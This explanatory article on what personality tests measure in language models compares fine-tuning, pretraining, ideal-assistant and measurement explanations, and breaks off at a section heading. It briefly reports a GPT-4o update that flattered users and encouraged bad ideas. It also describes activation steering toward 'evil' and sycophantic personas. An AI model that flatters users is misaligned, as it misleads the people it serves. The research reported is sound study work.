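# What personality tests measure in language models: four competing explanations

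## How a language model takes a personality test

A personality test turns a person's answers about themselves into scores on a few traits. Researchers most often use the Big Five: openness (imagination and interest in ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (trust and sympathy) and neuroticism (proneness to worry, low mood and irritation). Psychologists identified these traits by studying which everyday words for character tend to describe the same people. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting one small piece of text after another.

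On personality tests, most language models score like pleasant, diligent, calm people. Researchers disagree about why, and some doubt that the scores measure anything in the model. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the tests work on people.

### Scoring by hand

The usual Big Five test is a self-report inventory, in which respondents rate how well each of a list of short statements, called items, describes them. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of these items, has a 50-item version with ten items per trait. Respondents describe themselves as they generally are now, rating each item from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate").

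Four of the ten extraversion items are enough to show how the scoring works. Agreement counts toward extraversion on the two forward-keyed items and against it on the two reverse-keyed items. The scorer therefore flips each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 2 | 2 |
| Start conversations | forward | 4 | 4 |
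| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 3 |

The trait score is the average of the last column, 13 divided by 4, or 3.25. If someone marks 4 for every statement, the two reverse-keyed answers become 2 and the score is 3, the middle of the scale. With only forward-keyed items, the same person would have scored 4 and looked like an extravert. Tests include reverse-keyed items partly to keep a response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, from being mistaken for a trait.

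Longer inventories use the same arithmetic. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) presented a 120-item version that divides the traits into thirty narrower facets, and researchers often give it to models. Trait labels can differ between inventories. The 50-item form measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so agreeing with "Worry about things" lowers the score on that form but raises it on an inventory that measures neuroticism.

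### Why psychologists believe a human score

A score of 3.25 would be worth little if the same person scored 1.5 a week later. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent results, whether across repetitions, equivalent forms or the items of a single scale. For consistency across items, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. In its standardized form,

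alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with one another. IPIP figures for an early set of 20-item Big Five scales give an average correlation of .31. The formula turns that into .90, which is the average alpha in the same table. Answers chosen at random come out near zero. Length helps as well: ten items with the same average correlation would reach only .82. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the home page of a newer inventory, accordingly recommends the full test over its 30-item and 15-item short forms for most studies.

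Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after, and high reliability does not guarantee it. For example, answers to ten vocabulary questions would be highly consistent with one another, but the questions would be a poor test of extraversion. Evidence for validity has to come from outside the scale, such as other measures of the same trait or how high scorers later behave.

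Factor structure is the pattern of which item scores rise and fall together across many respondents. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of groupings that would account for the correlations between all the items. In human samples, they find five groupings that match the five traits. If scores on "Start conversations" moved with scores on "Like order" instead of with scores on "Am the life of the party", the average of the extraversion items would have no clear meaning.

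Psychologists trust a human score because it repeats, because the answers behind it fit the five-trait pattern and because it predicts conduct to some degree. In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) take a stricter set of conditions from the psychological literature. They require a trait to be internal to the person, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations. It must also differ between people, influence behaviour and summarise that behaviour fairly. They argue that language models meet none of these six conditions in full. However, theirs is a position paper based on other people's experiments, and for some conditions, including stability over time, the evidence they collect is too thin or too mixed to count firmly against the models.

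According to IPIP, the order of the items and the choice between three, five or seven response options generally matter little when people take personality inventories. Researchers who gave the inventories to language models could not assume that this would hold for the models.

### Base models and assistants

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed role. Given a questionnaire item, it may well write another item instead of answering it.

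Fine-tuning covers all the training after that. Developers typically start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies. They then use methods such as preference optimization and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. The chatbots that people use are this kind of model, and most published personality scores describe it. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version therefore helps show where a pattern came from, if the researcher can get usable answers from both.

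### Putting the items to a model

A typical prompt looks much like the paper version of the test. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents one statement beginning with "You", lists five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate" and requests a single letter. A script converts the letters to numbers from 1 to 5, flips the scores for reverse-keyed statements and averages the results by trait, as in the example above.

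Some researchers put each item in a fresh prompt, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did this with a 300-item inventory, keeping the wording that human respondents had seen. They also ran conditions in which the preceding items stayed visible. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) instead put whole questionnaires into one prompt. A model that gets all the items in one prompt can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, as a person with a paper form can, but it cannot do this when each item has a fresh prompt.

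The instructions vary too. Fedorinina and her co-workers wrote theirs in Russian and told each model that it was a human filling in a psychological questionnaire. They chose this wording because it produced the fewest refusals and the most scorable answers of the versions they tried. That is a sensible technical reason, but the wording also tells the model to answer as a human rather than as itself.

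The researcher must then decide what counts as the answer. The simplest choice is the text that the model generates. A setting called temperature controls how random that text is. At zero the model gives its most likely answer, while at higher settings its answers can differ between runs. Alternatively, the researcher can use the probability that the model assigns to each option. If a model gives "3" a probability of .1, "4" a probability of .6 and "5" a probability of .3, its average answer is 4.2, which is more precise than "4". Probabilities also make it possible to score a base model that would otherwise write other text instead of choosing an option. However, they are often unavailable for commercial models, and they may not match what the model would write in an ordinary conversation.

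Researchers also have to decide what counts as a respondent. Alpha and factor analysis describe how answers vary across many respondents, and a model answering once is only one. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent and compared them with 20,993 people. Others get many respondents from one model by assigning it personas, which are characters described in the prompt. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) had models imitate a wide range of personas, then examined whether the answers formed the human five-factor pattern.

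Testing many models can show whether the test tells them apart, while testing one model with many personas shows how it portrays different people. Reliability figures from personas need careful interpretation. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), GPT-4 answered a short questionnaire for a population of simulated people, and the extraversion items reached an alpha of 1.00, meaning that the answers to them rose and fell together almost perfectly. Random answers with the same average scores had an alpha of around zero. The simulated answers were coherent, but each prompt had already described a character for GPT-4 to portray, so the alpha is little evidence about a character of GPT-4's own.

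### Situations in place of self-descriptions

Many inventory items describe things a language model doesn't do, such as leaving belongings around or going to parties. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) found that eight models refused about half the items on standard inventories when they could answer freely. The researchers built a test called TRAIT to avoid self-description.

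One personality test for language models was built from 71 items in two human questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). GPT-4 was used to expand these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. Each description was then matched with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, which gave 8,000 questions, 1,000 for each of the eight traits. In one question based on "I'm outgoing and sociable", someone takes walks to clear their head but finds that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and the model must choose what this person should do. Two of the four options suit someone high in extraversion, such as keeping the walks social, and two suit someone low in it, such as walking alone. The model's score for a trait depends on how much probability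 it gives to the options that suit someone high in that trait, averaged over two arrangements of the answers.

In free answers, models refused 53.9 percent of the time on the Big Five Inventory but 3.1 percent of the time on TRAIT's Big Five questions. Two psychology professionals judged a sample of 200 items and correctly identified options as high or low on a trait 97.5 percent of the time, so the options, at least, express what they are meant to.

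It is less clear whether a model's choices are consistent. Across the five situations built from one agreeableness description, models split their choices three to two in 51.9 percent of cases, while coin tosses would produce that split in 62.5 percent. Lee and colleagues take the variation as a sign that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation, as a person's conduct also does. It could equally mean that some of the situations have little to do with the trait. TRAIT comes closer to measuring conduct than an inventory does, but the model is still picking from a list of answers about someone else's problem.

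### The usual profile

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two of the inventories described above. The scale runs from 0 to 100.

| Trait | 50-item inventory | 120-item inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 | 66.7 |
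| Agreeableness | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 | 38.5 |

Openness and agreeableness are high on both tests, conscientiousness is above the midpoint and neuroticism is below it. Extraversion differs by 19 points between the two tests, although they are supposed to measure the same trait. Larger models have similar scores. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all scored high on openness and agreeableness and comparatively low on neuroticism, though ChatGPT was less conscientious than the other two and only Grok leaned toward extraversion. Chittem and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sixteen traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, all three models averaged at least 4.6 for warmth and for emotional stability, and no more than 2.2 for anxiety. The studies that Zierahn and colleagues reviewed mostly found high openness, conscientiousness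 and agreeableness and low neuroticism, but their results for extraversion were mixed.

Fedorinina and colleagues found one large exception to the calm profile. They told 22 recent models, in Russian, that they were human and gave them an older questionnaire, the Eysenck Personality Inventory. Almost all of the models scored high on neuroticism. The experiment had no English version and no version without that instruction, so it is unclear whether the questionnaire, the language or the assigned role produced the anxious answers.

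### Four explanations

One explanation of the usual profile is that it comes from fine-tuning. Developers train models to be helpful, careful and even-tempered, and the questionnaire measures the result. Another is that it comes from pretraining, where a model learns from human writing which traits go together and how different sorts of people talk. The ideal-assistant view is that the model answers as it predicts an ideal assistant would. This resembles social desirability, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. The measurement view is that the score depends on the wording and format of the questions, so a different form of the test can produce a different profile.

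The four explanations partly answer different questions, so several can be true at once. The fine-tuning and pretraining views are about which stage of training produced the pattern. The ideal-assistant view is about whether the answers describe the model in general or a role it presents when someone questions it. The measurement view is about whether a stable pattern exists at all. For example, pretraining might supply the character of a courteous helper, fine-tuning might make that character the default, and a badly balanced questionnaire might then exaggerate it. Only the strongest form of the measurement view, that no stable pattern exists, conflicts with the other three, because they all try to explain such a pattern.

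A pattern that comes from training can still be real. A nurse who learned on the ward to stay calm is a calm nurse if the calm lasts through a bad night. Likewise, patience that a model learned in fine-tuning is a real disposition if the model shows it under many wordings of the question and in long, difficult conversations. If the patience appears only in questionnaire answers, it isn't a real disposition, whichever stage of training produced those answers.

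## The view that fine-tuning produces the scores

According to the fine-tuning view, chatbots score as agreeable and calm on personality tests because developers trained them to write agreeable and calm replies. A base model has learned from both angry and patient writers, and it can continue a text in either voice. Fine-tuning makes the patient voice far more likely, which changes the test scores. Developers may have wanted this profile, or it may be a by-product of training for helpfulness.

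### From polite replies to a calm score

Fine-tuning can produce these scores without any personality test in the training. In RLHF, raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Suppose a user complains for the third time that some code doesn't work. One reply apologises and tries another fix, while the other tells the user to read the instructions properly. Most raters will choose the apology. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies. Training then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores higher.

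Fine-tuning could change the answer to an item such as "I often lose my temper" fairly directly. Users do ask chatbots whether they ever get annoyed, and if raters prefer a composed answer, the model has been trained on nearly the same question. The change could also spread from conversations that have nothing to do with temper, because the same network produces both an apology about code and the answers to the questionnaire. An adjustment that makes the model write like a patient person when it apologizes may also make it answer the questionnaire like one, and a patient person would mark this item "Very Inaccurate".

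Some evidence suggests that training on conversation changes how a model answers questionnaires. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker's reply was high or low on a chosen Big Five trait. To make the replies resemble human writing, they used text generators trained on about 850,000 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's trait scores. They then fine-tuned models on the dialogues. On two standard inventories, fine-tuning produced stronger traits than prompting did, and the correlations between traits were closer to those in human data. Because Li and colleagues were trying to produce particular traits, their result shows that fine-tuning can change scores but doesn't show how it affected the scores of any ordinary chatbot.

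### How far a reward moves an answer

A chatbot that developers train only for a high reward can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training goal becomes

average reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones (the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how heavily drift counts. The probabilities that achieve this goal best are

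new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products must still be rescaled to add up to 1. With two options, the formula multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first option's reward minus the second's.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a base model gives "Inaccurate" and "Accurate" a probability of 50 percent each on "I often lose my temper", and that "Inaccurate", the calm answer, earns 2β more reward. Fine-tuning multiplies the even odds by exp(2), which makes them about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the calm answer. Its probability rises to 7.4 divided by 8.4, or about 88 percent.

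The same reward gap has different results for different starting points:

| Calm answer before training | Calm answer after training |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |

Reward training reweights answers that the base model could already give. If the base model almost never gives the calm answer, a moderate reward leaves it rare, and no finite reward can produce an answer whose starting probability is zero. The fine-tuning view therefore always depends partly on the probabilities the model learned in pretraining.

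The trait score also moves on a five-point scale. If the base model spreads its answers evenly over the options, and each step toward "Very Inaccurate" adds half of β in reward, the average answer to the temper item falls from 3.0 to about 2.1, a clear move toward calm on a neuroticism inventory.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and researchers usually don't know what reward a questionnaire answer would earn. The formula also doesn't cover instruction tuning, which uses imitation rather than reward. But it applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

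### Six models before and after

If fine-tuning produces the profile, a base model should lack it and its tuned version should have it. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six such pairs of small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model was given the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model produced 27 outputs per item, three for each combination of three temperature settings and three background instructions, one of which was blank and another "You are a helpful assistant".

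The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. The results fit the usual profile well but don't explain its high conscientiousness.

The size of the shifts is harder to determine. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate from the trait scores whether a set of answers came from a base model or a tuned one. Openness had a coefficient of 1.48, so when openness is one standard deviation higher and the other scores stay the same, the odds that the answers came from a tuned model are about 4.4 times as high. The same increase in agreeableness roughly doubles the odds, and in neuroticism it reduces them to about 0.3 times what they were. A logistic coefficient doesn't measure the distance between two groups, so it doesn't support the researchers' description of tuned models as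 about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness. The result for agreeableness, the trait that people might most expect fine-tuning to raise, only just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = .041).

The regression also makes "no significant change" a weaker finding than it sounds. It means that conscientiousness didn't reliably help to tell the two kinds of model apart once the other five scores were included. If fine-tuning raises several traits together, that alone can make one of them look unimportant.

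Answers from the tuned models also varied less, significantly so for every score except agreeableness. Han and colleagues report a drop of 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation in their introduction, but 60 to 66 percent across traits in a figure caption. Both sets of figures appear in the September 2025 version and in the later revision. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the middle one, and the introduction may use a different measure. Until the researchers explain the difference, it is safest to say only that variation fell.

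The fall in variance is weaker evidence for a settled personality than it may seem, because any training that concentrates probability on one option will make the answers steadier, even if the option has nothing to do with character. In the invented example above, moving from an even split to 88 and 12 percent cuts the variance of the answers by 58 percent.

Han and colleagues also found that the scores were related differently in tuned and base models. Among the tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. Among the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation. This could mean that fine-tuning makes scattered answers reflect one coherent character. But a general tendency to choose flattering answers would also raise all the favourable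 scores together. *The Personality Illusion*'s summary for general readers describes the tuned models' answers as both more consistent and more socially desirable, which is compatible with either reading.

Some of the difference between base and tuned models could also come from the prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a separate prompt that ended with "My rating is", for the model to complete. And if a base model answers partly at random, its scores will be near the middle of the scale, so almost any definite pattern of answers from a tuned model would look like a personality that fine-tuning had added.

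Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found a shift toward socially desirable traits in instruction-tuned models compared with their base versions.

### An earlier comparison, and a disagreement about openness

In 2024, Lee and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models using TRAIT, a test in which a model chooses what someone should do in an everyday situation. The fine-tuned models averaged 78.3 out of 100 on agreeableness, compared with 66.7 for the base models, and 91.0 on conscientiousness, compared with 81.7. On the three antisocial traits, the fine-tuned models averaged 9.3 and the base models 27.0. But the fine-tuned group included GPT-4 and Claude, while the base group consisted of small open models, so part of the gap may come from size or different pretraining.

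A better test compared versions of one model from different stages of its training. Tulu 2 is an open chatbot based on Meta's Llama 2, and its developers released one version saved after instruction tuning and another saved after DPO. The table compares the changes in its TRAIT scores, in points, with the directions Han and colleagues found.

| Trait | Han and colleagues: all fine-tuning | Lee and colleagues: instruction tuning | Lee and colleagues: DPO |
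|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | higher | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | no significant change | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | no significant change | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Agreeableness | higher | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | lower | −16.5 | +2.7 |

Fine-tuning raised agreeableness and lowered neuroticism in both experiments, even though one used self-descriptions and the other used choices about other people's problems. The experiments found opposite effects on openness, which may be because the two tests measure different things. A model can describe itself as curious and full of ideas and still advise people to take the cautious option, which TRAIT would score as low openness. This explanation is only a guess, but the conflicting results mean that it is not yet safe to conclude that fine-tuning generally raises openness.

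Nearly all of the change in Tulu 2's scores came from instruction tuning, so imitation of example replies explains much more of the change in this model than raters and rewards do. Lee and colleagues measured whether text expressing a high level of each trait outweighed text expressing a low level in the training data. The instruction-tuning data leaned clearly one way on most traits, and the scores moved in the same direction as the data for seven of the eight traits in TRAIT, all but narcissism. The DPO data were almost perfectly balanced. This fits the reward formula, because if warm and cold replies earn the same reward on average, there is no gap between them to move the score.

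The imbalances in the training data match the direction of the score changes but not their size. Openness had by far the largest imbalance, yet its score changed the least. The researchers also sorted the training text with a classifier trained on TRAIT's own questions, so the test and the explanation of its results are not fully independent. On a standard inventory that the classifier was not trained on, it correctly identified whether the level of a trait was high or low about 94 percent of the time, but identified the trait itself only 65 percent of the time.

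### By-product or aim

Until recently, most public descriptions of fine-tuning did not mention personality. In its early research, Anthropic aimed to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. Training for those goals could also produce a pleasant manner, since raters may find a warm reply more helpful than a curt one with the same content.

Training for approval can also produce unwanted traits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had tuned partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on fine-tuning, that the company's tests before release had not caught the problem. Psychologists count compliance as a facet of agreeableness, so a model trained to please would probably score higher on that trait, even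 though its developer did not intend to change its personality.

Some developers now shape character on purpose. In "Claude's Character", a 2024 post that Lambert quotes, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3 was its first model with "character training" as part of fine-tuning. The goal was richer traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Amanda Askell, who worked on this at Anthropic, described the procedure in an interview. She wrote descriptions of the traits the model should have. The model then generated requests that would bring out a given trait, wrote replies and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. These rankings replaced human preferences, though Anthropic's post says researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

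Curiosity and open-mindedness are close to what psychologists call openness, so a high openness score from a recent Claude model may partly reflect what Anthropic was aiming for. A longer document that Anthropic later used in training describes Claude as having warmth and care for people, traits close to agreeableness. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave.

These documents are good evidence of what developers intended but weaker evidence of why a particular model gets a particular score, because outsiders can't see how much of the training went into following them. Lambert similarly complains that one company may work hard to follow a mediocre document while another barely follows an excellent one.

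### Training a character on purpose

An open experiment avoids that problem, because anyone can inspect the data. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small open models eleven different characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. Lambert is one of the co-authors. The method has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous one, for instance, claims to enjoy gentle teasing.
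2. A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts in its usual manner. DPO then teaches it to prefer the in-character replies to its own.
3. The newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these texts.

The manner of the answers changed more than their content. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model flatly refused. The sarcastic version mocked the user's bodybuilding ambitions, and the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, but neither said where to buy steroids.

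Maiya and colleagues doubted that a model's self-reports were reliable, so they didn't use personality inventories. Instead, they told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which it had chosen. Another language model judged which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 such replies, the researchers calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against one another.

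Training for the loving character reduced arrogance and similar traits, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The fine-tuning view depends on training affecting other traits in this way. If training a model to be caring also makes it less arrogant, then training it to be patient with confused users could plausibly change its answer about losing its temper.

The models also became more alike. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained to have the loving character. If developers at different companies train for similar ideals, their chatbots could converge in the same way, which would help explain why so many of them have the same pleasant profile.

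To test whether the new characters were more than superficial, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop any role-play and answer as their true selves. Models given a character only in the prompt often returned to the ordinary helpful-assistant style. On average, the trained models kept their character more reliably than models whose character came from a prompt or from direct changes to their internal activations. In another test, the untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier that identified the character from the continuation scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For models trained without the self-written texts, it scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

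These results are the best evidence that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting character. But the same language model that supplied the in-character replies for training also judged which traits the trained models showed. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters. All three models had also been through ordinary instruction tuning before the experiment, so the results show that fine-tuning can replace one assistant character with another, but not where the original character came from.

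### What a change in scores can't settle

Suppose a model's agreeableness score rises from 3.1 to 4.4 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has changed the model's answers, but it may have done so by creating a new disposition, by bringing out a character that the base model could already portray, or by teaching the model how an assistant should answer questions about itself, with little effect on its other behavior.

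The last possibility is a serious concern for questionnaires. Preference training can directly reward a modest, even-tempered self-description, whether or not the model behaves that way elsewhere, and Han and colleagues found that the tuned models' self-reports rarely predicted what the models did in other tasks. But this can't easily explain why Tulu 2's agreeableness rose by 22.9 points on TRAIT, which doesn't ask models to describe themselves. It also can't easily explain why the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained showed up in replies to ordinary requests that didn't ask about personality.

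The possibility that fine-tuning brings out an existing character is harder to rule out. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the pleasant pattern was partly present before fine-tuning. The base models scored 66.7 on agreeableness and 81.7 on conscientiousness, where an even split between high and low options would give 50. Their scores were nearly three-fifths as far above 50 as the fine-tuned models' on agreeableness, and about three-quarters as far on conscientiousness. These fractions are rough because the two groups of models were poorly matched. The base models may also have scored high simply because sensible advice is more common than bad advice in their training text.

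Deliberate character training doesn't show that fine-tuning creates traits either. A prompt alone could make the original models act sarcastic or loving for a while, so training may have made their default a behavior they could already produce. To establish that fine-tuning had created a trait, researchers would need to show that no reasonable prompt could make the base model display it. They could also track persona vectors (directions in the model's internal activations that raise or lower a trait) from pretraining into fine-tuning.

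### Results that would count against the view

The simplest evidence against this view would be a base model that scored just as agreeable and calm as its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning could not then be the source of those scores. Researchers would have to give both versions the test items in the same format and check that the base model was responding to the items' content. Developers usually keep the base versions of commercial chatbots private, so outside researchers would mostly have to run this test on open models.

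A stricter experiment would vary the fine-tuning itself by training two copies of one base model on the same tasks, with equally correct answers written warmly for one copy and coldly for the other. If fine-tuning produces the scores, the copies should differ in agreeableness, both on inventories and in open conversation. If they scored the same, the pleasant profile would have to come from something the copies share, such as their pretraining or the form of the test. The work of Li and of Maiya makes equal scores unlikely when training strongly targets a trait. It is weaker evidence about training on ordinary helpful replies, which lean more mildly toward a trait and are what most chatbots learn from.

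Neuroticism would be the best trait for such tests because its fall after fine-tuning is clearer in Han and colleagues' results than the rise in agreeableness, and TRAIT also shows the fall. If low neuroticism did not depend on the tone of the training replies, the fine-tuning view would lose one of its best-supported findings.

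## The view that traits form in pretraining

The pretraining and fine-tuning views both attribute a chatbot's calm, agreeable scores partly to what the model learned in pretraining, but the pretraining view gives this much more weight. Before fine-tuning, the model has already trained on text by patient, anxious, boastful and careful people. According to the pretraining view, it has learned to portray them all, and fine-tuning selects among those portrayals.

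### Why predicting text might require traits

Authors leave signs of their character in what they write, and those signs help to predict what they will write next. Suppose half the authors in a body of text are irritable and half are patient. An irritable author uses a harsh word in 20 percent of sentences, a patient one in 2 percent. A model that ignores authorship will always give a harsh word an 11 percent chance, which is wrong for everyone. A model that keeps track of the author does better. After one harsh sentence, the odds that the author is irritable are 20 to 2, or about 91 percent, so the chance of a harsh word in the next sentence becomes

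0.91 × 20% + 0.09 × 2% ≈ 18%.

After ten sentences without a harsh word, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so it should push a model to work out what kind of person is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reasoning and defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The persona selection model also starts from this argument. According to that model, fine-tuning picks the assistant from characters that the language model has already learned to portray.

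The argument doesn't establish that a model represents irritability, because the model could get most of the gain in this example by learning only that harsh words follow harsh words. To represent the trait, it would need something internal that connects the trait's many signs, so that a sarcastic remark on the first page of a story raises the probability it assigns to a slammed door on the third. Only experiments can show whether models have anything like this.

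Even if they do, the argument doesn't show that a base model has a temper of its own. With no clues about the author, the model in the example predicts the average of 11 percent, which matches neither kind of author.

### Early comparisons with human text and human scores

Two studies from 2022 looked for human traits in models that had not been fine-tuned as assistants. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) compared the writing of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with text like its training data. OpenAI never released the training text, so the researchers used a test set from the same collection of web pages. They used a classifier to judge whether each passage better fitted a label such as "extraversion" or its opposite, then converted the result to a score from 1 to 5.

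When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its trait scores had almost the same distribution as those of the web text. The researchers measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows with how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. The distances for the five traits were between 0.03 and 0.10 without a prompt, and between 0.14 and 0.63 when GPT-2 continued the items of a personality inventory.

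Karra and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 inherits the traits of its training data, but they treat the text prompted by the inventory as the better guide to the model's own personality, because most web text is factual and shows little character. That choice is doubtful because the scores depend partly on what the inventory items say. GPT-2 continued the item "I don't talk a lot" with a remark about being an introvert, as any good predictor of text would, since the item had already described the speaker. The scores also depend on how much of each answer the classifier scores. Using only the first sentence instead of the whole answer shifted the distributions by 0.25 to 0.59, about as much as the inventory prompts did.

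The close match for unprompted text is better supported but less surprising, because a model that imitates its training text well should reproduce the distribution of almost any feature a classifier can measure in that text. The result shows that GPT-2 learned the range of voices on the web, not that it consistently writes in one of them.

Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave a 50-item inventory to GPT-2 and to BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They put a gap in each statement, as in "I am ___ the life of the party", and the model chose one of five words from "never" to "always". All ten trait scores fell within 26 percentile points of the human median, taken from a sample of about a million people. The researchers took this as a sign that the pretraining text reflected the spread of personality in the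 population.

It is easy to score within the human range. In this scoring system, someone who chose "sometimes" for every item would get 20 out of 40 on every trait, which is within the human range, though low for agreeableness and openness. Random answers would also average 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and all ten of the models' scores are within about two standard deviations of that average.

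Another of their experiments supports the pretraining view better. They had 404 people take the inventory and write a short paragraph describing their personalities. They then placed each paragraph before the items and had the models answer. After outliers were removed, the models' scores correlated with the writers' own scores at up to 0.48. Shared vocabulary may explain some of that correlation, since a writer who mentions anxiety is using nearly the same words as an item about stress. Still, two small models with no assistant training had learned to connect a person's self-description with answers to differently worded statements.

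The same flexibility makes it hard to say that either model had a personality of its own. Scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability varied across almost the whole human range, depending on the text that came before the test items.

### How to find a trait inside a model

Questionnaires can't show when a model learned to represent a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its pretraining. The earliest of the 17 was saved after 4.2 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and the last after 6.1 trillion.

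In each copy, they looked for vectors for four personas: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. For the evil persona, the procedure went as follows:

1. They wrote five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In each pair, one Alex wants to cause suffering and the other wants to help people. They followed every description with the opening of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.
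2. The model continued each text. A second language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the intended character and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both.
3. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, at one layer of the network. They averaged the activations over the evil continuations and over the kind ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The subtraction removes much of what the two sets share, such as English grammar and wallets, and leaves a direction that separates evil from kind.
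4. To check that the direction did something, they added it to the activations while the model continued new situations that contained no description of Alex's character. They then measured how much the evil score rose.

The addition in the last step was

new activation = old activation + c × μ × v/‖v‖,

where v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length and μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. The number c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that typical length. For the base copies of OLMo-3 it was 0.5, or 0.3 for humor, so these were large pushes.

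### Vectors from the first days of training

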